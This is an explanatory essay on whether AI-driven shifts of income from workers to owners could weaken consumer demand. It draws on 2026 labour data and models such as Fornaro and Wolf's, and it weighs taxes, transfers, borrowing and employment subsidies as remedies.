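# Taxing and redistributing AI income: whether it could sustain consumer demand, why it is slow to be enacted, and what leaks across borders

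## How could AI concentrate income, and has it done so yet?

Most people in a market economy earn wages. A smaller group, and to a lesser degree anyone with a pension fund, also receives profits, dividends, interest and rent from what they own. Artificial intelligence could shift income from workers to owners, because a firm that uses software for a task stops paying a person to do it. Economists and politicians have therefore begun to discuss taxing the gains from AI and giving part of the money to households. Some argue for this on grounds of fairness. Others worry that, because wage earners spend most of their income and owners save more of theirs, an economy in which more income goes to owners might produce more than its households buy.

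In late 2026, the concentration of income through AI is still hypothetical. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, and the job figures showed real signs of AI's effects, but only in a few occupations and age groups.

### An economy of 100

An economy that produces goods and services worth 100 a year also generates 100 of income. If workers receive 60 as wages and benefits and owners receive the other 40, the labour share of income is 60% and the capital share is 40%.

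Suppose a shop in this economy replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and keeps one employee to oversee them. The example comes from *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a survey of expert opinion for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Output per worker rises and the wage bill falls. The saving can go to customers as lower prices, to the maker of the kiosks, to the remaining employee as a raise, or to the shop's owners as profit. If competition is strong, most of it goes to customers, who spend the money on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Economists call this the productivity effect. If competition is weak, or the supplier of the machines has few rivals, more of the saving stays as profit. The labour share falls if owners keep most of the gain and new work does not grow fast enough to replace the work lost. It can also fall without layoffs, whenever pay per hour grows more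 slowly than the value of what an hour of work produces.

The effect on spending depends on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra unit of income that a household spends rather than saves. Suppose workers earn 60 of every 100 units of income and spend 90% of it, while owners earn 40 and spend 50%. Workers then spend 54 and owners 20, for a total of 74, and firms, government and foreigners buy the remaining 26. If automation moves 10 from wages to owners and output stays the same, workers spend 45 and owners 25, so household spending falls to 70. The fall of 4 equals the amount moved (10) times the difference between the two propensities (0.4), and it would be zero if owners spent the same share as workers.

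Aggregate demand is the total spending of all these buyers on the economy's output. To sell the whole 100, firms, government and foreigners would now have to buy 30. They may well do so, for instance by building data centres, but models of a demand slump differ on whether they would keep doing so. These percentages are invented. In US data, saving rises steeply only among the highest lifetime earners, so how much of the income is saved depends heavily on who the owners are.

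### Where the income could collect

The shift from labour to capital favours people who already hold wealth. The top fifth of US earners held 71% of the country's wealth in the 2020s, up from 61% in the 1990s, according to Hoham and Yang's analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*. Pension savers would gain something from higher profits, but most of the extra income would go to that top fifth.

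Income can also concentrate among workers while the labour share stays the same. If call-centre staff lose 10 in pay and the engineers who run the AI systems gain 10, wages still add up to 60. But if the call-centre staff would have spent 95% of that money and the engineers spend 70%, household spending falls by 2.5, and tracking only the labour share would miss the cause.

AI could also concentrate income among firms and countries. A single AI developer can serve thousands of businesses, so profits that used to be spread across an economy may go to a handful of companies. A country that buys its AI from abroad could lose the wages without gaining the profits. In the example, part of the 10 would leave the country, where its tax office could not easily reach it.

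### What taxes and transfers already do

Governments in rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income by taxing high incomes at higher rates and paying transfers, which are payments to households that require no work or goods in return, such as pensions, unemployment benefit and child benefit. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), citing the Berkeley economist Antoine Levy, reports that the top tenth of Americans probably receive about half of all income before tax, and that most estimates put their share at between 30% and 37% after taxes and transfers.

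Transfers also steady spending when people lose their jobs. Hoham and Yang simulated a rise in US unemployment from 4% to 6% and found only a small effect on total consumption, because unemployment compensation and other federal programmes replaced part of the lost pay. That result applies to a mild, temporary downturn. Unemployment benefits in most US states run out after about six months, so they do little for workers whose occupations have disappeared.

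The money comes from a tax base, meaning the income, spending, wealth or activity that a government taxes. In most rich countries, most revenue comes from taxes on wages (income tax and social security contributions) and consumption (value-added and sales taxes). Taxes on company profits raise much less. Tawil notes that employers pay no payroll tax on an AI system, which gives them another reason to automate and means that revenue can fall even at unchanged tax rates if a smaller share of income goes to workers.

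### Jobs in late 2026

US employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force and people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Over the year the labour force shrank by a million. Some workers could therefore have been displaced without raising the unemployment rate, though retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labour force. The largest job losses in November were in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transport and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000), which are not the sectors where analysts have found the main effects of AI.

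The most quoted figure on AI itself is a count of layoffs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. They included only cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI, so the total leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include too much, since a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps its own tally, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work. His firm's monthly figure reached a record 38,579 in May and had dropped to 1,265 by October. Such large swings probably reflect what companies choose to announce as much as what their software can do.

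Goldman's modelling, which does not rely on announcements, put the net drag in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. By contrast, construction jobs exposed to data centres have run 319,000 above trend since 2022, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Comparing groups of workers gives better evidence. A Stanford preprint of November 2025, which Tawil cites, found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports a gap of about 19% in a Stanford study from August 2026. Older workers are affected differently. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest and take about five weeks longer to find a new job. *Employment Data Now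 Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Goldman's August judgement that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", and adds that a Goldman memo in October described them as spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Effects of this size can be serious for the workers concerned but too small to show up in national totals.

### The labour share

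The labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year before, or a little under one percentage point, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series. The series covers businesses outside farming and leaves out government, so it is close to the labour share of national income but not identical.

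Most of the fall in workers' share of income came before generative AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the share at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. It was still 63.9% in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. The news site GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline. AI may have contributed to the last percentage point or two of the decline, but the share is a ratio of pay to output, so it cannot distinguish the effect of AI from that of an ordinary profit boom or of inflation that outpaces wages. Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7%.

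The drop since 2000, about 11 points, is close to the size of the shift in the economy of 100. That example predicts weaker household spending, and research from the Federal Reserve (2025) found that from 2012 US consumption ran about 4.5% below what its earlier relationship with income and wealth implied. A shift of income towards people who save more could explain the gap, but so could other causes, such as greater caution among households after the financial crisis. Either way, the gap opened ten years before ChatGPT was released.

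### Who does the spending

In 2025 a widely repeated estimate from Moody's Analytics, a research firm, put the top tenth of Americans by income at 49.2% of consumer spending. The firm later lowered the figure to 45.8% after revising its method to allow for taxes. The share in official survey data is half as large.

| Measure | Top 10% | Top 20% | Trend | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 45.8% (2025) | 57.2% (2020s average) | Rising for three decades | Disposable income minus estimated saving |
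| Hoham and Yang | not given | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) | Up from 53% in the 1990s | Moody's method, with taxes deducted |
| Consumer Expenditure Surveys | 22.9% (2024) | 38.3% (2020s average) | Almost flat | Households report their own spending |
| US government prototype | 25.7% (2023) | not given | 26.3% in 2000 | Survey pattern applied to national accounts |

Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, a review for the Minneapolis Fed, explains that Moody's estimates how much each income group saves and treats the rest of its income as spending. Because Moody's does not observe purchases, any error in the saving estimate becomes an error in the spending estimate. Levy objects that if the top tenth have at most 37% of disposable income and save a larger share of it than other people, their share of spending should be below 37%. Horwich partly answers this by noting that rich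 households can borrow against their assets and spend more than their income.

The survey has the opposite weakness. It now captures less than 60% of the spending in the national accounts, and it seems to miss rich households especially. Hoham and Yang found that the top fifth receive 47% of income in its sample, against 60% in a Federal Reserve survey that covers the wealthy better. The top tenth's true share of household spending very likely lies between 23% and 46%, or 17 to 34 of the 74 that households spend in the economy of 100.

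Even the trend is uncertain, although Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's estimates, defends the rise more firmly than the level. Recent data point away from further concentration. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that real median family income rose 7% while the mean fell 6%, so income inequality narrowed slightly. Each survey records income from the previous year, so the latest figures are for 2024, too early to reflect the AI systems of 2026. *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) reports newer data in the same direction, though economists warn that borrowing may be hiding the real gap.

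In Hoham and Yang's simulations, consumption in a more concentrated economy dropped less when the job market weakened and more when returns on assets fell, because more of its spending depended on wealth. The differences were small.

### How far displacement might go

People disagree much more about AI's future effect on jobs than about its effect so far. Tawil sorts forecasters into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. Among the alarmed, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and a report from Senator Bernie Sanders' office warned that the US could lose nearly 100 million jobs over ten years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the patient and expect large effects to take decades. Among the excited, the investor Marc Andreessen believes technology never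 destroys jobs on balance. Tawil also places the economist David Autor in this group. Autor thinks AI could revive middle-skill work if institutions steer it that way, but he declines to call this a forecast. Goldman's estimate of job losses falls between the extremes. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) gives it as just over 9% of US jobs, roughly 70 times the layoffs the bank has counted so far.

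Two disagreements account for most of this spread. One is about how fast AI improves and how fast firms adopt it. In April 2026 Tawil cited poor results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in support of the patient view. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on it, in a run verified by ARC Prize, the test's maker, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The patient view now depends more on slow adoption, for which there is some evidence, since only 25% of US workplaces used AI at Goldman's latest count. The other disagreement is about how much new work AI will create. Finnish firms that bought advanced industrial machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used it to make new products. But hand-weavers' wages and jobs collapsed in the early nineteenth century once the mechanised loom spread. The effect on jobs depends heavily on whether customers want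 much more of a product when it gets cheaper. They may for software and health care, but it seems less likely that halving the price of lawsuits would double their number.

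## Can automation leave an economy short of buyers?

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an imaginary memo dated June 2028. It describes an economy in which AI works very well and consumers can no longer afford what it produces. In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak. The firm labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction", but investors still reacted to it. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo had partly caused that week's dip in share prices. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

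### The scenario and the reply

In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the saving on AI. A typical company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Laid-off workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and automate in turn to protect their margins. Weak sales don't slow automation, because AI lowers a firm's total costs. The labour share drops from 56% to 46% in four years.

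Citrini Research's memo puts most emphasis on who loses their jobs. White-collar workers earn and spend more than average, so in the memo a 2% fall in their employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. The memo puts the top tenth of earners' share of consumer spending at more than half, which is higher than even Moody's estimates. If their share is smaller, spending would fall less for each job lost.

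Two days later Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, published a rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citadel Securities, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported it as a decisive refutation, and on one point it was. The memo uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Flight answers that this is impossible as a matter of accounting, because every unit of measured output is also a unit of spending by a household, a firm, the government or a foreigner. If output rises, some part of spending must have risen with it.

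The accounting doesn't determine how large output will be, though. When firms lack buyers, they cut production, and output and spending fall together. In the memo, this happens as GDP shrinks for two quarters in a row by mid-2027. The important question is whether output can fall below potential output, which is what the economy would produce if everyone who wanted work had it. AI could raise potential output while actual output falls.

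### How a slump could happen

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, built a model in which automation can leave an economy short of buyers. The model has two kinds of household. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners of capital value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, and they save a larger share of their income as they grow richer.

In the model, production consists of many tasks. Machines can do some of them, only people can do the rest, and firms automate every task they can. The share of tasks that machines do equals the capital share, so if machines do 40% of the tasks, owners of capital receive 40% of income. Advances in AI allow machines to do more of the tasks. The central bank initially holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant.

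If an economy's output is Y and the capital share is J, workers earn (1 − J) × Y and spend all of it. For all output to be sold, owners must buy the remaining J × Y, either as consumer goods or as investment in new equipment. That amount is also their income, so the economy is in balance only when owners' income equals their consumption plus investment.

How much owners consume depends on their wealth, and their wealth is the value of the income their capital will bring in. At a fixed interest rate, that value depends only on J × Y. Investment is either constant, in the simplest version of the model, or depends on J × Y as well. The balance condition therefore contains J and Y only as a product, and just one value of the product satisfies it. If AI raises J, Y has to fall in the same proportion:

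new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share

In the economy of 100, owners start with an income of 40 and spend a total of 40 on consumption and investment. Suppose AI raises the capital share from 40% to 43%. If output stayed at 100, owners would receive 43, but they would save part of the extra 3 and firms would be left with unsold goods. Firms cut production and lay people off, those people spend less, and production falls again. The process stops when output has fallen by 7% to 93, where owners' 43% share is again worth 40.

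Workers bear the whole loss, with their income falling almost 12%, from 60 to 53, while owners' income stays at 40. The model's equations and parameter values imply that employment ends about 13% lower.

At full employment, the same advance in AI would have raised output by 10%, to 110. Fornaro and Wolf chose the 10% gain as a compromise between pessimistic and optimistic forecasts of AI's benefits, and they call their calibration highly speculative. Weak demand also does lasting damage in their model. At a fixed interest rate, poor sales cancel out the incentive to invest that better machines create, so firms never build much of the equipment that the higher output would need. No single firm has a reason to avoid automating, since most of the resulting loss in sales falls on other firms.

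US history shows how much the formula's prediction depends on holding the interest rate fixed. Since 2000 the capital share of US businesses has risen from about 36% to 47%. The formula predicts that a rise of this size should have cut output by almost a quarter, but output grew. The model leaves out foreign trade and the US government's large deficits, and real interest rates fell a long way during the first two of those decades. Fornaro and Wolf point out that their model would lead one to expect falling rates, and that Cho and Williams have documented a link between the labour share and interest rates. The formula is best read as an estimate of the shortfall in demand that something else has to offset.

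### What interest rates can do about it

If the central bank sets whatever interest rate keeps everyone employed, the slump in the model becomes a boom, and output rises to 110. A lower rate gives owners less reason to save, raises the value of what they own and makes investment cheaper. Workers receive a smaller share of the larger output, 57%, but their income still rises from 60 to nearly 63. At first, however, they consume less than before, because the labour share falls as soon as firms automate, while most of the productivity gain arrives only after firms have built the new equipment.

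Fornaro and Wolf find two obstacles to this policy. One is inflation in the early years. Automation reduces firms' need for labour, so at first everyone can stay employed only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall through rising prices. A central bank that refuses to allow this inflation has to accept unemployment. Later, as the productivity gains come through, inflation drops slightly below target.

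This runs against the common view that AI will lower prices by making production cheaper, which Kevin Warsh argued when he was in line to chair the Federal Reserve. The model includes that effect too, and which effect is larger depends on the technology. AI is inflationary if it replaces many workers but saves firms little money. Flight (2026), in *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, also expected upward pressure on prices, but for the more familiar reason that AI companies are spending heavily while tariffs and lower immigration restrict supply. With US inflation at about 3.7%, deep rate cuts would be hard to justify regardless of AI's effect on jobs.

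The other obstacle comes later and involves the natural rate, the interest rate that keeps an economy at full employment. In the model, this rate rises at first, while firms invest heavily in automation, and then sinks below its starting point because workers have less to spend. Central banks can't push interest rates much below zero, since savers would switch to cash. If the natural rate falls below that floor, the central bank can't restore full employment by cutting rates, and the economy stays in a slump.

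The simulation does reach the floor, with severe losses of output, but this result depends on Fornaro and Wolf setting the floor at a real interest rate of zero. Without that floor, the rate would have fallen no more than about half a point lower. With inflation at 2%, a nominal interest rate of zero is a real rate of −2%, which would have been low enough. An ordinary central bank could probably offset a shift of three percentage points in the labour share, but it might not be able to offset a shift of 15 points.

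Central banks also have only one interest rate for the whole economy. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada study, models an economy in which AI affects one sector more than another. It finds that AI reduces demand for labour in the short run even when it makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that this causes unemployment unless the central bank loosens policy. But lower interest rates stimulate every sector, including those without unemployment. That is one reason to consider other tools, and Fornaro and Wolf suggest adding employment subsidies.

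Citrini's memo goes further and describes rate cuts failing altogether, because cheap credit can't change the fact that an AI agent costing $200 a month does the work of a product manager who earned $180,000 a year. This confuses the loss of a particular job with a shortage of total spending. Lower rates won't bring back that job, but they can still raise spending on other things and so create other jobs, provided there is work left that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

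### Owners who have all they want

Interest rates work by persuading people with money to spend or invest it. A more radical worry is that owners might not want more goods at any interest rate. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the fishermen move to the coconut groves, fish become cheap and everybody may be better off. Then someone invents a mechanical coconut harvester. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the only remaining customers are the 10 owners, who want 200 in total.

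His numerical version, like the economy of 100, starts with a labour share of 60%. Workers spend 90% of each extra unit of income and owners spend 20%, a weighted average of 62%. Households also spend 38 on basic consumption whatever their income. Output settles where it equals spending, at 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

Then advanced AI cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. The average propensity to consume drops to 23.5%. Lower prices lead households to raise their basic consumption, but only from 38 to 40, because they already have most of what they want. Output falls by nearly half, to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

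To keep output at 100, basic consumption would have had to double, to 76.5. The result depends on whether that is plausible, which is more a question about human wants than about AI. Imas gives the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People did not use 40,000 times as much light, but they spent what they saved on other things. Flight makes the same point using John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would by now work 15 hours a week. Keynes was roughly right about productivity, but people chose to consume more instead of working much less.

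The example also assumes that money owners don't spend drops out of the economy. When Imas lets them invest it, investment has to rise from 15% of output before AI to more than half afterwards to keep output at 100. If interest rates hit their floor before investment rises that far, output falls to about 37.

Imas thinks advanced AI will probably not shrink the economy. He expects the labour share to fall much less, and more slowly, than in the example. He also expects owners to want new things, as earlier generations came to want air conditioning and foreign travel, and their savings to pay for developing those products. He thinks governments would act before growth turned negative. But he concludes from the exercise that weak demand could hold AI-driven growth down towards the lower end of current forecasts.

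In the model in *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, the danger is too little saving instead of too much. Young people save out of their wages, and those savings pay for the economy's equipment. Automation lowers wages, so saving falls and the stock of equipment shrinks over several decades. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then ends 4.2% below where it started. The economy becomes poorer because it invests too little, not because it lacks buyers, so a policy that moved money from savers to spenders would make matters worse.

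### When borrowers lose their incomes

Citrini's memo adds a financial crisis to the fall in spending. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders made those loans expecting borrowers' incomes to hold roughly steady. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) works out how this could amplify a slump, describing the exercise as a stress test, not a forecast.

On Chen's assumptions, a household whose income is one and a half times its debt payments has about a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year. A permanent income loss of 20% raises that chance to 18%, and a permanent loss of 30% raises it to 40%. A moderate loss of income among heavily indebted professionals could therefore cause many defaults. Lenders that take losses tend to lend less to everyone, which cuts spending further.

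Chen acknowledges that this would become a national crisis only if the income losses were permanent, hit many borrowers in the same places at once, and came when lenders couldn't or wouldn't renegotiate. Regional collapses are more common. House prices fell 40% in Detroit as its car industry declined in the 2000s, and 30% in Houston after the energy bust of the 1980s.

Chen also simulates the feedback that Citrini described, in which lost wages weaken demand and weak demand leads firms to automate faster. New kinds of work counteract this feedback. In the simulation, if AI progresses rapidly and the government does not respond, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years, compared with 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

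Several of the model's inputs make the outcome worse than the evidence requires. The equations require workers' and owners' propensities to consume to add up to one, so if workers spend 85% of extra income, owners can spend only 15%. In the research Chen cites, owners spend 30% to 40%. The top fifth of earners account for between 47% and 65% of all spending in the model, compared with 38% in the official survey. In theory, the spiral becomes a runaway one once AI capability grows faster than a certain threshold. Under Chen's formula and parameter values, that threshold is about 44% a year even before new kinds of work raise it. The fastest growth in the simulations is 40%, so a runaway spiral seems unlikely to be producing the results.

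Even with these inputs, the typical outcome is harmless. Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different parameter values, and in the median run new work absorbs the people AI displaces. About 14% of runs end with demand more than 30% short, but that share reflects the range of values Chen chose to try and is not the probability of a crisis. The paper's wage data also don't show that the process has begun. Pay grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations than in others between 2019 and 2023, but this was also true between 2015 and 2019, and the slowdown from one period to the next was not statistically significant.

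### What could replace the missing spending

Investment in AI is currently supporting demand. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, credits the AI boom with supporting demand and making growth "surprisingly resilient" despite trade tensions and higher energy prices. Flight put US investment in AI at $650 billion, about 2% of GDP, in early 2026. If AI had caused the last two percentage points of the fall in the labour share, household spending would be lower by 0.8% of GDP, at the spending rates assumed in the economy of 100. On those figures, AI has so far added more demand than it has removed.

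Data centres are worth building only if someone eventually buys what they produce. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, demand starts to fall short when the investment boom ends. Firms could then invest in something else, but they would need to expect customers for that too.

Owners also spend more when their wealth grows. Flight stresses that profits don't vanish, since companies reinvest them or pay them out, and governments tax them. Fornaro and Wolf include the effect of wealth on spending but assume it is weak, with an owner spending $1 more when their shares gain $100. They concede that they may be too pessimistic, because owners could start spending and investing early if people expect AI to bring much faster growth. Spending based on wealth is less reliable than spending from wages, as it lasts only while asset prices stay high.

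Falling prices are a limited remedy for weak demand. If AI makes goods cheaper, a given wage buys more, and Citadel Securities relies heavily on this effect. Chen lists circumstances that would weaken it. Firms with few competitors may keep the savings as profit. Households spend much of their money on housing, health care and education, where AI may cut costs less. Mortgage payments also stay the same when other prices fall. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the slump happens even though firms are fully competitive and pass on every saving. Real pay per worker rises by about 1%, but 13% of workers have lost their jobs.

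Faster growth would help more, because workers' spending depends on how much they earn, not on their share of total income. If the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, workers as a group earn as much as before once output has grown by a third. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes a fall of exactly that size. In its extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, fast enough for output to grow by a third in a little over two years. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but this is because displaced workers must search for jobs in other occupations. The economy grows very fast even though the labour share falls five times as far as in Fornaro and Wolf's slump.

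New kinds of work could stop the labour share from falling so far. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share dips as AI spreads, then recovers to a level that depends on how many new tasks for people appear. It settles at about 40% with no new tasks and about 60% with enough to balance automation. Past technologies did create such tasks, but Citrini argues that those new jobs all needed humans, whereas AI keeps getting better at the tasks displaced workers would move to. Past experience can't refute this argument because it depends on how capable AI will become, and it grows more plausible as AI systems take over longer and more varied work.

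Flight's remaining argument is that all this will take time. Companies adopt new technologies slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. If they tried to automate office work all at once, demand for computing power would drive up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. This would limit the speed of automation more than its final extent, because high prices also encourage companies to build more data centres. The speed still matters a great deal, because slower automation gives new work and policy more time to catch up.

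### When demand would fall short

Flight thinks a lasting shortfall would require near-total replacement of labour, faster adoption, unlimited computing power, hardly any new investment and no response from government. These conditions are too demanding, because Fornaro and Wolf's model produces a slump from a three-point fall in the labour share. It does so because the central bank in the model leaves interest rates unchanged, a condition Flight doesn't list.

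For automation to leave an economy short of buyers, four conditions must hold. First, income must move from people who spend it to people who save it, faster than growth can make up the spenders' loss. Second, the savers must be unwilling to consume or invest the extra income at the going interest rate. Third, the central bank must be unable to cut that rate far enough, or unwilling to because inflation is already high. Fourth, the government must fail to fill the gap with its own spending or with transfers. If any of the last three conditions fails, the economy can sell what it is able to produce, although many workers may still end up poorer.

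Who owns the machines partly determines how likely the conditions are to coincide. Bayraktar finds in *The Demand Externality of Automation* that automation can help or harm the economy as a whole, depending on how much it raises productivity, which workers it affects and how concentrated ownership is. If the workers who lost wages also held the shares, little income would move from spenders to savers.

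While companies are still building data centres, their spending supports demand, and the main problem is likely to be inflation. A shortage of buyers would be a greater risk after the building boom, if the labour share had by then fallen a long way and interest rates were already low.

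## Would taxing owners and paying households restore the lost spending?

A government can make up for lost spending by taxing the owners who gained and paying the money to the households that lost income. Suppose again that automation moves 10 of an economy's 100 units of income from workers to owners, and that workers spend 90% of each extra unit. This time, suppose owners spend 30%, the low end of the estimates in the research Chen cites, instead of the 50% in the first example. Workers then spend 9 units less and owners 3 more, so total spending falls by 6.

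If the government taxes owners 10 and pays workers 10, it reverses both changes and restores the 6 of lost spending. This holds whatever share of income each group spends, provided that workers treat the payment like the wages they lost. The first fall in spending causes further falls as shops lose customers and lay off staff, but a transfer sets off the same chain in the other direction, so these later rounds don't change the size of the transfer required.

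A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same regular sum without conditions, has to be slightly larger in total than a payment to workers alone, because some of it returns to the owners who paid for it. If owners are a tenth of the population, the government must pay out 11.1 for workers to receive 10.

### How high the tax would have to be

In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, a rise in the capital share from 40% to 43% cuts output from 100 to 93 if the central bank holds interest rates fixed. They don't model a tax on capital income that pays for transfers to workers, but their formula extends to one. Owners' consumption and firms' investment now depend on the income that capital brings in after tax, and workers spend whatever the government collects. The formula becomes:

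new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ (new capital share × (1 − tax rate))

This step is not in their paper. It implies that output returns to 100 when the tax rate is 1 − 0.40/0.43, or about 7% of capital income. Owners earn 43, pay 3 in tax (3% of output) and keep 40. Workers earn 57 and receive 3, which brings them back to 60.

With the paper's parameter values, the transfer also restores most of the lost jobs, leaving employment about 1% below its full level instead of 13%. But the AI advance could have raised output to 110, and the transfer achieves almost none of that gain. Firms build equipment until its return after tax matches the fixed interest rate. Since owners still keep only 40, the stock of equipment doesn't change, and producing 110 would take nearly a quarter more equipment. Raising the tax rate to about 7.5% would bring full employment, with output at 100.6, and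 any further transfer would only raise prices.

The form of the tax therefore matters. If the government charged owners a fixed sum, whatever they invested, firms would have more reason to invest. The same equations then give full employment with output at about 107 and a charge of only 1.3, because the extra investment adds to demand. Real taxes on capital fall between these two cases, depending on how much of their investment firms can deduct. Reaching 110 would still take a lower interest rate, and if the central bank could cut rates that far, full employment in the model would require no transfer.

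These figures assume that workers spend everything they receive, that owners can't avoid the tax, that firms automate as much as before and that there is no foreign trade. A larger shift of income would need a much higher tax. If the capital share rose from 40% to 55% at a fixed interest rate, the tax rate would have to be 27%, and the transfer would equal 15% of output.

### Borrowing or creating the money

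A government could also borrow the money. If owners lend what they would otherwise have saved, nobody has to cut spending to fund the transfer, so a smaller transfer is enough. Borrowing 6.7 and paying it to workers raises spending by 6.

| Source of the money | Who receives it | Payment needed if workers spend 90% of it | Payment needed if workers spend 65% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on owners | Workers | 10 | 17.1 |
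| Tax on owners | Everyone equally | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Borrowing | Workers | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Borrowing | Everyone equally | 7.1 | 9.8 |

Borrowing suits a temporary shortfall, but a permanent fall in the labour share would force the government to borrow to fill the same gap every year. If it borrowed 6.7% of output annually to fund the payments, and the economy grew two percentage points faster than the interest rate, its debt would level off at more than three times annual output. If the interest rate exceeded growth, the debt would never level off. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds such explosive debt when a state promises a universal income with too small a tax base to fund it.

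The central bank could instead create the money. At first this works like borrowing, because households receive the same payment and owners pay no extra tax. Central banks generally pay interest on the deposits that commercial banks hold with them, so at ordinary interest rates new money costs the state about as much as short-term debt. Money-financed transfers can be more powerful if the central bank is willing to keep rates low while households spend the money. Owners might save more if they expected higher taxes to repay a debt. A credible promise never to withdraw the new money would remove that reason to save, but it would also make inflation harder to control later.

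### Paying everyone, displaced workers or employers

A universal payment can restore total spending and still leave displaced workers badly off. Suppose the economy of 100 has 90 workers and 10 owners. The average worker earns two-thirds of a unit, so a loss of 10 in wages is equivalent to 15 workers losing their entire wage. A universal payment totaling 11.1 gives each person 0.11, which replaces a sixth of a lost wage. Most of the money goes to workers who kept their jobs. Paying only the 15 displaced workers could replace their full wages for slightly less money.

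Targeting has its own drawbacks. An agency has to decide who lost a job because of AI and who would have lost it anyway, and a payment that stops when someone finds work discourages them from taking a job. Targeted and universal payments may also affect firms differently. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), replacing displaced workers' income reduces the demand lost with each automated job, whereas a universal payment adds the same amount to demand however many jobs firms automate.

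Fornaro and Wolf model an employment subsidy in which the government covers part of every firm's wage bill and charges owners a lump sum to fund it. By their equations, a 5% subsidy would raise workers' share of output from 57% back to 60%, at a cost of 3% of output. The transfer above costs the same, but the subsidy also lowers employers' labour costs without rising prices having to erode workers' pay. In their simulation, inflation stays closer to target at first, and the later slump at the interest-rate floor is milder.

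The effect of employment subsidies on investment depends on the state of the economy. At full employment, subsidised workers consume more, so the central bank raises interest rates and firms invest less. In a slump, their extra spending gives firms a reason to invest more. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments could get the same effect without a new programme by cutting taxes on labour. They assume a subsidy too small to change which tasks firms automate. Subsidies also don't help people whom no employer would hire even at the lower cost, so they become less useful as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

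### If wages become a small part of income

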